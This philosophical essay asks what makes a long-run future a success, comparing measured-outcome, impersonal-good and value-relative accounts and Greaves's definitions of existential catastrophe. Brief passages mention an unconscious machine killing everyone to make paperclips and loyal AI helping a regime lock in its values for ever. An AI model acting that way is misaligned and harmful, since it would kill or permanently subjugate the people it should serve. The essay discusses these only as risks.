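# What Counts as Success for the Long-Run Future, and Whether It Depends on Whose Values Are Used

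## What it means to call a future a success

Philosophers and forecasters who write about the far future mean different things when they call a course of history a success. Some mean that a population survived, grew or gained power. Others mean that things went well, regardless of who is judging, or that things went as a particular group of people would have wanted. The difference seldom matters in everyday cases, because a thriving town tends to do well in all three senses. Over thousands or billions of years, however, a future can succeed in one sense and fail in the others.

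*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a possible future in which people learn to "upload" their minds by scanning a brain finely enough to run it as software. Uploads copy themselves and compete for work. To save money, they buy abilities such as arithmetic and language from separate suppliers instead of using their own, and eventually they outsource even decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals drive out any upload that insists on doing its own thinking. If loose networks of specialised modules prove more efficient than whole minds, the process could end in an economy far richer and more intelligent than today's, but with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom presents this as a possibility, not a forecast.

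Although that society succeeds when judged by wealth, technology or staying power, Bostrom thinks it a catastrophe because nobody is there to benefit. He does not object to machines replacing humans as such, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. Philosophers say that something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to, as money is. Bostrom points out that most people value corporations and states only instrumentally, for what they do for the people in them. An economy with nobody in it contains only things of this second kind.

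### Two accounts that both look at outcomes

The admirer and the critic of this economy both judge it by its outcome, but they disagree about which feature of that outcome counts.

On the measured-outcome account, success is a describable fact about an outcome, such as survival, population, range or power. Desmond and Ramsey (2023), in the *Introduction* to the essay collection *Human Success*, note that biologists can use the word this way for an ant or a bird as easily as for humans. Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological growth, applies this kind of standard to whole civilisations. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the aim is to work with nature's tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations, which are better at extracting free energy (energy available to do work) from the universe. The notes would not favour Bostrom's society, since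 they predict that unconscious intelligences will lose out to conscious ones. If that prediction turned out false, however, the energy standard alone would give no reason for regret.

On the impersonal-good account, an outcome is a success if it is good in itself, whoever judges it. This too is a claim about the outcome, but measurement could not confirm it. Two people might agree on every measurable fact about the empty economy and still disagree about whether it is good.

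*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) contrasts two futures. In the first, AIs and cyborgs spread through the galaxy, make art that humans could not understand, argue about politics and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the second, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Machines control the galaxy in both, and humans are marginal or gone, so a measure of success based on expansion or control could give both the same score. The essay, however, treats a future like the first as "basically fine" and one like the second as "catastrophic".

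On the value-relative account, an outcome succeeds or fails only by the standard of a specified set of values. Calling a future a success is therefore an incomplete claim unless the speaker says whose values are being used.

### One place or two

The disagreement is about whether success depends only on the outcome or also on a set of values. In the measured-outcome and impersonal-good accounts, success is a property of an outcome *o*, written S(*o*). In the value-relative account, it is a relation between an outcome and a set of values *V*, written S(*o*, *V*).

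The two forms are closer than they look, because fixing one input of a two-input function leaves a function of one input. *2-Place and 1-Place Words* illustrates this with an old magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. Fred, the artist, assumes that any monster with eyes would find her attractive. His mistake is to treat attractiveness as a function of the woman alone, when it also depends on the admirer. Once someone specifies the admirer, the woman is the only remaining input. She scores 5 on the function that Fred uses and 0.01 on the one that the monster uses, and Fred and the monster can agree on both numbers. Programmers call this "currying". For example, fixing one input of *plus* at 2 leaves a function that adds 2 to any number.

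Similarly, fixing the values *V* turns the success relation S(*o*, *V*) into a property, S<sub>V</sub>(*o*). "This future fails by the standards of medieval monks" is a claim an atheist can check and accept. So someone who holds the value-relative account need not think success is a matter of opinion, because whether an outcome meets a given set of values can be as plain a fact as any other.

People still disagree about whether any *V* is privileged, which would let them drop the subscript and speak simply of success. On the impersonal-good account, one is, though strictly the goodness lies in the outcome, and a set of values is correct when it matches that goodness. The measured-outcome account replaces *V* with a metric. Anyone who holds it must justify the choice of metric, because the word "success" implies a standard, as McShea (2023) argues in *Evolutionary Success*. On the value-relative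 account, no *V* is privileged.

*Introducing Better Futures* (2025), by the research group Forethought, defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true regardless of what anyone thinks. Antirealism denies this. Forethought suggests that the two sides can usually translate each other's claims. Where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can think of the preferences "I'd have given some ideal reflective process". This lets both sides discuss the same futures, but the antirealist's version depends on who is reflecting. Unless reflection leads everyone to the same preferences, *V* in that version has a different value for each person.

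Some philosophers think that the two-place form applies to all goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) traces this "end-relational" theory to Paul Ziff and Stephen Finlay. A good knife is good relative to what people usually want from knives, which is cutting, and on this theory every other claim that something is good also refers to an end, even if the speaker doesn't state it. An obvious objection is that people who say "pleasure is good" in moral argument do not seem to have left anything out. J. L. Mackie accepted that they speak of a goodness that is relative to nothing, and concluded that they are mistaken. Finlay replies that their claims are relative, and that ordinary features of conversation explain why they seem not to be. Whoever is right, it is harder to interpret the claim that a future is good than the claim that a knife is, because a whole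 future has no customary purpose for listeners to assume when the speaker states none.

Being good *for* someone is easily confused with being good according to someone's values. To say that something is good for Jack is to say that it benefits him, which may be true whatever he or anyone else values. Philosophers disagree over whether all final value is value for someone or whether some things can be good simpliciter, that is, without being good for anyone. If nothing can be good without a beneficiary, the economy in Bostrom's case has no final value, however magnificent, because no one is in it. The dispute is about what an outcome must contain to be good, and people on either side can hold that its goodness does not depend on who judges it. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, finds that arguments from the concepts alone have not settled the dispute and suggests turning to considered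 judgments about what has value.

### Three futures, three orders

Here are three hypothetical futures with invented figures. In future A, a vast machine economy without consciousness runs for a billion years. In future B, there are ten billion happy people at any one time for a million years, and present customs die out after five hundred years. In future C, a hundred million people, each as happy as those in B, keep present customs for ten thousand years.

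| Future | Duration | Happy years of life | Present customs last | Rank by persistence | Rank by total wellbeing | Rank by attachment to those customs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: machine economy | 1 billion years | none | not at all | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| B: ten billion happy people | 1 million years | 10 quadrillion | 500 years | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| C: society that keeps its customs | 10,000 years | 1 trillion | 10,000 years | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

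Each future in the table ranks first under one standard. People can therefore agree on every figure and still disagree about which future is best, and better forecasting would not settle the disagreement. Small changes to a standard also matter. B has ten thousand times as much total wellbeing as C, but the same average wellbeing per person.

The three right-hand columns are standards, which are distinct from the three accounts. The accounts differ over what gives a standard its authority, and each is compatible with a wide range of standards. For example, a moral realist could believe that the survival of a tradition is good in itself and rank C first on the impersonal-good account. An antirealist could care most about total wellbeing and rank B first, while holding that this ranking reflects only their own values.

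The choice of standard also determines what is worth working on. The usual way to compare options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Forethought's example, there is an 80% chance of avoiding a catastrophe that would leave the future worth roughly nothing, and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one (a future as good as humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well). The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing the risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Under a standard that counts only survival, every surviving future is worth 100%, so with the same probabilities, removing the risk gains 20 points and improving the surviving future gains none.

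### What the value-relative account does not say

The value-relative account uses somebody's values to judge results, though people sometimes take it to be about attitudes instead. The person who ranks C first does so because the customs last in C. None of the three accounts settles what people may do to bring about a good outcome. Forethought makes this point about its own work, which concentrates on outcomes without assuming consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on the value of what it produces.

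A value-relative account does not imply that only satisfied desires matter, though it is persistently misread that way. If someone wants a forest to stand for a million years, we can place the value in the forest's standing or in the satisfaction of the desire. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, separated these two readings in a debate about preference utilitarianism, which bases intrinsic value on what people want. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (2018) draws a similar line for theories of what is good for a person. The "object view" assigns value to the thing desired, and the "combo view" assigns it to the combination of the desire and its coming true.

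The readings give different answers when desires change. If success means satisfying desires, one can succeed by altering people until they want whatever they will get. A future with no forest, full of people engineered not to miss it, might then count as a great success, but it fails by the values of the person who wanted the forest. Fred's case shows why. The function he uses to rate women does not refer to Fred, so it would give the same results if he died or changed his mind. Similarly, a future can succeed or fail by a set of values that nobody alive in it still holds. On the value-relative account, "satisfy as many desires as possible" is one *V* that a person might adopt, with no special standing.

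The values that guide the future could become permanent. *Value lock-in* defines lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future of Earth-originating life can no longer change. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could make extreme forms of lock-in technologically feasible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes some ways this could happen. A regime can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could more easily ensure the loyalty of AI supporters. Advanced AI might also let people make agreements that bind them indefinitely, even if every party comes to regret them.

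A locked-in future may score very well by the values that someone locked in, but that gives people with different values little reason to call it a success. Future C could be locked in, with machines enforcing the old customs on people who would otherwise have dropped them within a century. Or each generation might keep the customs because it likes them. If the test is only how long the customs last, the two versions score the same. Someone who values the customs only while people keep them freely is using a different *V*, and will rank the voluntary version far higher.

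## Success measured by survival, numbers and control

Judging customs only by how long they last ignores whether people keep them freely, but it is easy to do. Two historians who disagree about whether a custom was worth keeping can still agree on when it died out. The measured-outcome account makes the same kind of agreement possible for species and civilisations.

Desmond and Ramsey explain part of the appeal of measuring success by population and geographic range by comparing success with an older idea, evolutionary progress. A biologist who speaks of progress has to rank some forms of life as "higher" than others. Darwin was uneasy about this, and in a letter of 1854 he traced the confusion to an "unavoidable wish to compare all animals with men, as supreme". Population and range require no such ranking, since one species can outnumber another without being an improvement on it.

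Evolution can also seem to supply its own standard of success. McShea compares this idea to tennis, where the rules determine who wins and nobody needs a theory of value to call a champion successful. Natural selection has winners too, the organisms whose descendants are still around. If success just means winning at evolution, calling something successful seems to require no ethical judgment.

Survival matters to people with very different ideals. Someone who wants future people to be happy and someone who wants them to be devout both need there to be future people. Extinction would permanently end both projects, whereas survivors can change course. Few human aims would be better served by extinction, though returning the whole Earth to wilderness is an exception. People who agree on little else can therefore work together to prevent extinction. This is a strong argument for making survival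 a priority, but a weaker one for equating survival with success, because survival can be necessary for a good future without being what makes it good.

### What biologists count

Wilson (1990), in *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems*, defined success as how long a clade (a species and its descendants) survives, and dominance as the clade's abundance and its control over biomass and energy. He considered both words "risky" for their cultural history, but kept them because he thought some organisms plainly are successful and dominant. By his definitions, horseshoe crabs are successful but not dominant, while *Homo sapiens* is dominant but has hardly existed long enough to count as successful.

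Other biologists measure success differently. In *Human Success*, a review of the essay collection of the same name, Buskell starts with reproduction. By this measure, an organism succeeds when it leaves more descendants than others in its population. A second measure is how long a lineage persists. The four living species of horseshoe crab do extremely well on this measure because their lineage goes back to the Ordovician period, which ended more than 440 million years ago. For humans, Buskell adds geographic spread and the share of the world's biomass that a species manages and consumes.

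Ants are successful when success is measured by numbers. In *The Superorganism*, Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson imagine visitors reaching Earth a million years ago. According to Harvard Magazine's *Stinging the Dinosaurs* (2008), the visitors would have found 1,000 trillion social creatures from 20,000 species, mostly insects. Desmond and Ramsey use tardigrades, microscopic eight-legged animals also called water bears, as their example of success in population and range. Tardigrades live at so small a scale that they scarcely compete with humans, so their success does not reduce ours.

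*Homo erectus* gives humans the most reason to be modest about their success. This extinct relative spread far beyond the territory of any earlier hominin (the group that includes humans and their closest extinct kin) and lasted almost two million years, while *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old. Buskell reports that the anthropologist Susan Antón thinks people overrate human success because they compare humans with other primates, although our ancestors left the typical primate way of life nearly two million years ago. When Antón compares *Homo sapiens* with *Homo erectus* instead, its spread and adaptability look less remarkable. *Homo sapiens* does have much denser populations and shorter gaps between births. It is more successful by present population, since *Homo erectus* has no living members, but it has existed for much less time.

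These comparisons also depend on how broad each group is. Tardigrades are a phylum, one of the broadest groupings of animals, ants are a family of many thousands of species, and *Homo erectus* is a single species. A broader group tends to last longer and contain more individuals because it includes more species. Wilson's definition raises a further difficulty because it counts descendants. Many palaeoanthropologists think that later humans descended from an early population of *Homo erectus*. If so, its clade never died out, and we belong to it. Whether *Homo erectus* failed then depends on whether success requires the survival of the species or only of its line of descent.

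Humans succeed most clearly when success is measured by ecological dominance. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (2025) reports that by 2020, human-made materials such as brick, metal, plastic and glass outweighed all living things. The same review attributes extensive habitat loss and the current mass extinction to this scale of resource use. An ecologist could accept both findings and still question whether such dominance counts as success.

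### Why the trends give no single score

One way to choose among the measures of success would be to find out what evolution as a whole tends to produce. McShea lists, in a table, variables that researchers have argued show a large-scale trend. Several concern what organisms can do, such as sensing their surroundings, acting autonomously, behaving intelligently or resisting extinction. The others include metabolic rate, body size, ecological dominance, the diversity of life, entropy and several kinds of complexity.

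Researchers have documented a numerical trend across all life and its entire history for only three of these: body size, energy rate density (the energy that flows through each gram of matter per unit of time) and hierarchy (how many levels of parts within wholes an organism has, as when cells make up a body and bodies make up a colony). For most of the others, the evidence is qualitative or covers only some groups or periods. Buskell complains, for example, that Bernd Rosslenbroich, the biologist who proposes autonomy as a mark of human success, never makes the idea precise enough to show that people have more of it than tardigrades.

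Even perfect data on every variable would not yield an overall score. The trends have different causes and can conflict. Natural selection probably drives many of them. Others may arise because life began near a lower limit, such as a minimum size, and had more room to spread upwards than downwards. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon also argue that diversity and complexity tend to increase without selection, as accidents accumulate and make lineages and body parts less alike. If a species becomes more complex and therefore more likely to go extinct, it gains on one variable and loses on another, and evolutionary theory provides no way to weigh the gain against the loss. McShea expects biologists to reach a separate verdict for each variable, so the same lineage might score very high on one and very low on another.

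A researcher could combine measures of success by choosing a weight for each. The anthropologist Matt Grove, for instance, treats success as a combination of population, geographical spread and biomass. But choosing weights means deciding how much a wider spread makes up for a smaller population, and two people with different purposes may reasonably decide differently.

The direction of a trend also depends on the group and feature examined. The maximum number of cell types has risen across all animals, while the number of skull bones has fallen within the vertebrates. Hierarchy, one of the three well-documented trends, last reached a new maximum about 480 million years ago, in colonial animals called bryozoans.

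Records are especially misleading. The tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village, even if average heights are the same, because the city has more people. McShea similarly argues that if the number of groups grows, the highest energy use of any group will probably rise, even if nothing is pushing groups in general to use more. The rising energy use of the leading civilisation is therefore poor evidence of a general push towards using more energy.

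McShea also warns against changing standards halfway through an argument. A writer might cite thousands of years of population growth as proof of human success and then cite effective population control as further proof. The first claim relies on what evolution promotes and the second on what people want, two of the six sources of value he distinguishes. Each claim may be true by its own standard, but neither supports the other.

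### Energy, planets and intelligence

Writers about the far future often measure success by energy use instead of population and range. The best-known scale comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 was studying how much information a distant civilisation could transmit across space. He defined Type I as a technological level close to the Earth's at the time, with energy use of about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> ergs per second, or 4 trillion watts, so humanity already qualified. A Type II civilisation commands the energy of its own star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. Popular accounts usually define Type I as using all the energy available on a planet, which humanity does not do. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Centauri Dreams, 2014), which reproduces his original wording, complains that later writers tend to read their own preoccupations into the types without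 much concern for what he wrote.

Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale, usually written as

K = (log<sub>10</sub> P − 6) / 10,

where P is a civilisation's power use in watts. Each whole step means ten billion times as much power. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, which gives a score of about 0.7, and it would have to use about 500 times as much to reach 1. Sagan's formula is as neutral as a thermometer. It becomes a standard of success only when someone decides that a higher reading is better.

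24/7 Wall St.'s *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents* (2026) reports that the rocket company SpaceX named Kardashev Type II as a goal in its prospectus, the legal document it filed before selling shares to the public. The prospectus defines this as "a civilization that harnesses the full energy output of our Sun". It ties part of Elon Musk's pay to "a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants" (Fortune, 2026). The document also gives survival as a reason for leaving Earth: "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs."

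Energy use, population and survival are separate targets. A Mars colony of a million people that relied on shipments from Earth would meet the population target but could not outlive the Earth. A civilisation could also collect most of the Sun's energy for its computers while its population shrank. Measuring success by persistence calls for caution too, because it would rank the dinosaurs far above humans. They lasted more than 160 million years, around 500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* so far, and their descendants, the birds, are still alive.

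Effective accelerationists go further and give a reason for aiming at growth. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022), the pseudonymous writers Beff Jezos and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", a process in which matter rearranges itself in ways that extract energy from its surroundings. They infer that futures in which matter has come to "capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy" are far more probable than others. In their view, living things replicate because more copies consume energy faster, and intelligence helps life find resources. They also see capitalism as "a form of intelligence" that moves resources to the organisations that use them best.

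They want to work with this tendency, which they call the "will of the universe" (the quotation marks are theirs). They expect civilisation to leave Earth, since "most free energy lies outwards". They see no need for the beneficiaries to be human, and write that effective accelerationism has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

Jezos and bayeslord describe their text as quickly put together, and they assert the step from the physics of energy-absorbing matter to markets without deriving it. But part of their case doesn't depend on the physics. They argue that competition and experiment help a society adapt, whereas central planners work from crude models of a system too complex to predict. Someone could accept this as a claim about how societies prosper without caring about the universe's supposed will.

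Even if the physics were right, it would not establish what anyone should aim for. In a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The biochemistry could be correct and the advice would still be terrible. McShea argues similarly that even if nature somehow turned out to value complexity, people could still value simplicity, and nature's preference would have no authority over them.

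The standard also changes within the notes. The physical argument is about turning free energy into entropy, but the stated aim is "converting it to utility at grander and grander scales". A forest fire is very good at producing entropy, but something counts as utility only if somebody has a use for it. The aim therefore depends on whose purposes matter, a question the physical argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

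### Desmond's two tests

Desmond (2023), in *Future Human Success*, argues that the biological measures fail when people apply them to their own species, which he calls the "problem of human success". People who measure their success by population size and ecological dominance are pursuing something that apparently cannot last and that few would want, which makes it "not really a concept of success". He therefore tests any proposed measure by asking whether it could increase indefinitely and whether that would be good. In his view, a measure that fails either test cannot be used to identify a long-term direction for humanity.

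For sustainability, he relies on a measure of how much plant growth people take. In *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) added the plant matter that people harvest or burn to the growth lost when farms and cities replace natural vegetation, then divided the total by what the land would grow if people left it alone. The result rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005, while population grew fourfold and economic output 17-fold.

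Both sides can use these figures. Humanity doubled its share of the land's productivity in a century, and that share cannot keep doubling. But economic output grew much faster, so Desmond allows that the economy might keep growing without using much more biomass. He also notes that Thomas Malthus in the 18th century and Paul Ehrlich in 1968 feared collapse and underestimated how much technology would increase harvests. Krausmann and colleagues project that the share would reach only 27–29% by 2050 if past gains in efficiency continue, but 44% if the world also gets large amounts of energy from plants.

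The fall in biomass use per person partly reflects what the measure leaves out. Use per person fell largely because crop yields rose, and the higher yields often came with soil damage, biodiversity loss and heavy use of fossil energy. Coal and oil also replaced firewood, and tractors replaced draught animals that had needed feed, which moved some of the burden to fossil fuels. Estimates of the share of plant growth that people take also vary with the method. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* (2023) cites an estimate of 33% for land plants, and *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* (2010) cites one of about 40%.

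Space enthusiasts propose getting resources from beyond Earth, but this would postpone the limit by less than one might expect. If energy use grew by 2% a year from today's level, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,500 years and the galaxy's in under 3,000. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no civilisation could spread fast enough to sustain that growth.

On desirability, Desmond thinks it safe to assume that endless growth in numbers and dominance is not what people now care about. He argues that people do not want a vast population if its members are miserable, and that many care about other species for their own sake. He admits that these attitudes are not universal. In Genesis, God blesses Abraham with the promise of descendants as numerous as the stars.

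A defender of the measures could object that this test changes the subject, because Desmond is judging a biological standard by human preferences. On McShea's view, neither standard takes precedence over the other. A species may succeed by one and fail by the other, with no further fact about which verdict is right. This defence is consistent, but it makes "success" only a label for a trend, with no implication that anyone should welcome or promote it. SpaceX and the effective accelerationists cannot use the word that way, because they are making recommendations.

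### Measuring sustainable persistence

The better reply is to measure success across time. This takes account of Desmond's complaint about sustainability, which is that, past some point, more people now means fewer people later. Suppose that one population reaches 20 billion and collapses to nothing after 200 years, while another stays at 5 billion for 10,000 years. The first contains only 4 trillion years of human life, and the second contains 50 trillion. Counting total years of life, or simply the length of survival, sensibly favors the second population without any appeal to happiness or justice. Long survival is also sustainable almost by definition.

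However, the revision depends on a judgment about what matters. Peak numbers are just as measurable as duration, so biology did not require the change. The defender chose duration because a boom followed by a collapse looks like a failure. McShea finds it hard to tell whether the claim that success is sustainability expresses personal values, the values of a culture or something that nearly all humans would approve.

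A tiny population that lasts a very long time does well on length of survival but poorly on total years of life. Measuring survival also requires choosing what must persist, whether the species, its line of descent or its civilisation, as the case of *Homo erectus* showed. Buskell reports the philosopher Marion Hourdequin's argument that even an uncontroversial ingredient such as lineage persistence allows several valid criteria.

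Revising a measure of success can also introduce ethical judgments presented as biology. Desmond's example is the eugenics movement, which also rejected population growth as a sign of success. Eugenicists worried that the wrong people were having the most children, so they judged success by the population's supposed quality instead of its size. Francis Galton hoped for a "highly gifted race of men". The eugenicists' concern with heredity spurred serious statistical research, and their idea of success provided the rationale for forced sterilisation.

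Sustainable persistence is a far more benign measure, but it doesn't by itself meet Desmond's demand that success be desirable. A population could live within its limits for a million years in misery. A defender could add the requirement that people's lives go reasonably well, and most people would consider that an improvement. But persistence would then be something like an indicator of good lives, used because it usually accompanies them and disregarded when it is misleading.

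## Success as an outcome that is good in itself

If persistence matters only as an indicator of good lives, one could ask directly whether an outcome is good. On the impersonal-good account, the answer is the same whoever asks. Two English philosophers gave the account its classic form but disagreed about what a good outcome must contain.

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), began with the idea that prudent people weigh the goods of every moment of their lives and don't count a moment for less merely because it comes later. He thought that we form the idea of "Universal Good" in the same way, by combining the goods of all human or sentient beings. It seemed self-evident to him that no individual's good is more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The phrase describes a judgment in which people give themselves no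 extra weight. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calls this kind of goodness "agent-neutral", meaning that it reflects no particular individual's perspective.

The principle covers how to count goods but not what they are. Elsewhere in the book, Sidgwick argued that all goods involve minds. He thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human could ever contemplate it.

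Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, considered it rational to aim at producing beauty even if nobody could ever see it. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody can ever see, one with the finest mountains, rivers and sunsets they can think of, and another that is "simply one heap of filth". Moore could not help thinking that it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist. If he is right, an outcome can be good without anyone to experience it.

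The argument depends entirely on the reader's reaction, which may be unreliable. We have to picture the two worlds to compare them, so we may be responding to how they would look to us. Moore himself gave unseen beauty only modest value. In *The Ideal*, another chapter of the book, he ranks certain states of consciousness, such as affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty, as by far the most valuable things. An economy without consciousness would therefore have no value for Sidgwick, and for Moore it would have at most the lesser value of an unseen landscape.

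### A verdict that does not shift with the judge

If a traditionalist and a utilitarian rank two futures in opposite orders, the impersonal-good account implies that at least one of them is mistaken, while the value-relative account allows both to be right. On the impersonal-good account, the standard also stays the same when people's values change over time, so a future does not become better because its inhabitants have learned to approve of it.

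Everyone could also be wrong about which future is good. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that only seemed desirable. The philosopher Toby Ord calls futures like this "desired dystopias". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes his examples, which include a world that never recognises some serious injustice and one in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

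Doubt about values also makes sense on this account, because it resembles doubt about any other fact. Bostrom gives the example of an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effects. Someone who is unsure whether biodiversity is valuable in itself, but sure that losing it would not be good, has a reason to prevent the loss. An antirealist can reason similarly about what they would value after reflection.

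The philosopher Bernard Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, objected that Sidgwick's standpoint separates the theory's justification from the dispositions that make up a person's moral identity. A mother does not love her child because the child's good is part of the universal total. Sidgwick's answer for everyday conduct was that people usually promote the universal good best by looking after those close to them. But this treats the mother's devotion as a means to the universal good, which is roughly what Williams objected to. The objection has less force against a standard for judging whole futures, because people can compare futures from Sidgwick's standpoint without adopting it in their family lives.

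### How Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe

Researchers who study threats to humanity's entire future use this account of success, and they call the worst kind of failure an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 definition covered the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later version makes the value judgment explicit by adding the word "desirable". It covers the "premature extinction" of such life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

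Bostrom says that the seriousness of a risk depends on the standard used to evaluate it. He considers using a particular agent's preferences, which would suit an adviser to that agent, but chooses an "ethically warranted assignment of value" instead. He doesn't try to settle which moral theory determines that assignment.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is still partly descriptive, because it counts all premature extinction, even cases that some theories of value would judge fairly benign. He adds that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad, since one might prevent a worse one. He classes extinction among "existential successes" if humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential and dies out only when the universe can no longer support life.

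Ord's shorter definition of existential catastrophe, from *The Precipice* (2020), is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It covers extinction without naming it, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. He doesn't specify exactly how much potential must be lost, but he requires that very little remain. If humanity's potential is great enough, making the present state of civilisation permanent would count as an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may do lasting damage.

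A person can use either wording without believing that outcomes are good independently of what anyone values. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) bases its definition on "value", which it explains as "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". Read literally, this makes the definition relative to the values of whoever uses it, so two groups could adopt the same definition and disagree about whether a given event was a catastrophe.

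### Greaves's candidates

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a series of definitions and looks for counterexamples to each. The simplest defines existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. But humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe worth trying to prevent. Early extinction also need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if humans evolved into something else, or if artificial intelligence or another species took their place. It would depend on whether the successors had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. In a note, Greaves adds that even an AI that felt nothing could replace humanity without catastrophe if it went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well.

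People who want to conserve existing things of value could resist that conclusion. Mogensen points out that they may count radically alien descendants as a loss, however happy those descendants are. Greaves's claim is about impartial value and does not establish what such people should be attached to.

Her second candidate definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This life need not remain on Earth, since flourishing settlements elsewhere would be just as good. The existence of unrelated aliens would not make up for its loss, because the definition concerns the amount of value lost, not the share of the universe's value that it represents. This definition is too narrow because it leaves out disasters with survivors. A nuclear war might reduce humanity to permanent subsistence, a totalitarian regime might take lasting control of the world, or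 climate change might permanently shrink the population that the Earth can support.

Greaves's third, broader definition covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the amount that would be lost if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Under this definition, nobody can be certain at the time that a catastrophe has happened, because a regime that looks permanent may fall. Trivial acts can also count as catastrophes. Helping someone across a road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and might lead unforeseeably to a tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it "arguably a little strange" to call the help a catastrophe, but she doesn't consider this decisive. Nobody could have known to prevent it, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in tyranny.

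The fourth candidate avoids the problem by using expected value. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E<sub>C</sub>(V) > α × [E(V) − E<sub>X</sub>(V)],

where E(V) is the expected value beforehand, E<sub>C</sub>(V) is the expected value given *C*, and E<sub>X</sub>(V) is the expected value given immediate, painless extinction. The fraction α is large, perhaps 50% or 90%.

The phrase "given *C*" raises a problem, which Greaves illustrates with a case of secret lock-in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dictatorship has taken over the world, and its subjects think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI has made it permanent. On a scale where extinction is worth 0, their future is worth 5 if the regime is permanent and 80 if it isn't, so its expected value is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 80 = 72.5. Then they find proof that the regime is permanent. If we update on this news in the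 ordinary way, the expected value drops to 5, a loss of 93%, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

That seems wrong, because the discovery only revealed the damage. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which counts what an event would cause and ignores what it would be evidence for. Finding proof does not make a regime permanent, so the expected value stays at 72.5. The takeover still qualifies because it did cause the damage.

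Greaves uses evidential probabilities, or how likely things are given what the evaluator knows, so whether an event counts as a catastrophe can vary with the evaluator and the date. This relativity is limited because the verdict depends on the evaluator's information but not on their values. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind, which would remove even the dependence on information. Greaves thinks this option is reasonable but more complicated, because it requires specifying which level of scientific description supplies the probabilities.

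The last group of definitions, which includes Bostrom's and Ord's, is based on lost potential. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys none of it, because the best future remains possible, even though the expected value may have fallen by about 99%. Potential could also mean the expected value if humanity acts as well as it can. But a lasting tyranny is a catastrophe partly because people are not expected to act well, so this version excludes some of the cases that worry researchers most. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value. Her preferred definition is the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

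Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define an "existential eucatastrophe", the opposite of an existential catastrophe, as an event that greatly increases expected value. Overthrowing the dictatorship would be one, and the origin of life probably was too.

### Could a definition avoid value judgments?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, because some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative language and people with different values might find descriptive terms easier to share. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp make a related complaint that the field's dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value instead of by human extinction.

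Greaves is not convinced that a descriptive definition would help, because people with different values would still disagree. They would agree on which events were existential catastrophes but not on how bad those events were, whereas under an evaluative definition they would agree that existential catastrophes were terrible but not on which events qualified. She also notes that the only purely descriptive definitions so far are based on extinction, and these leave out permanent tyranny.

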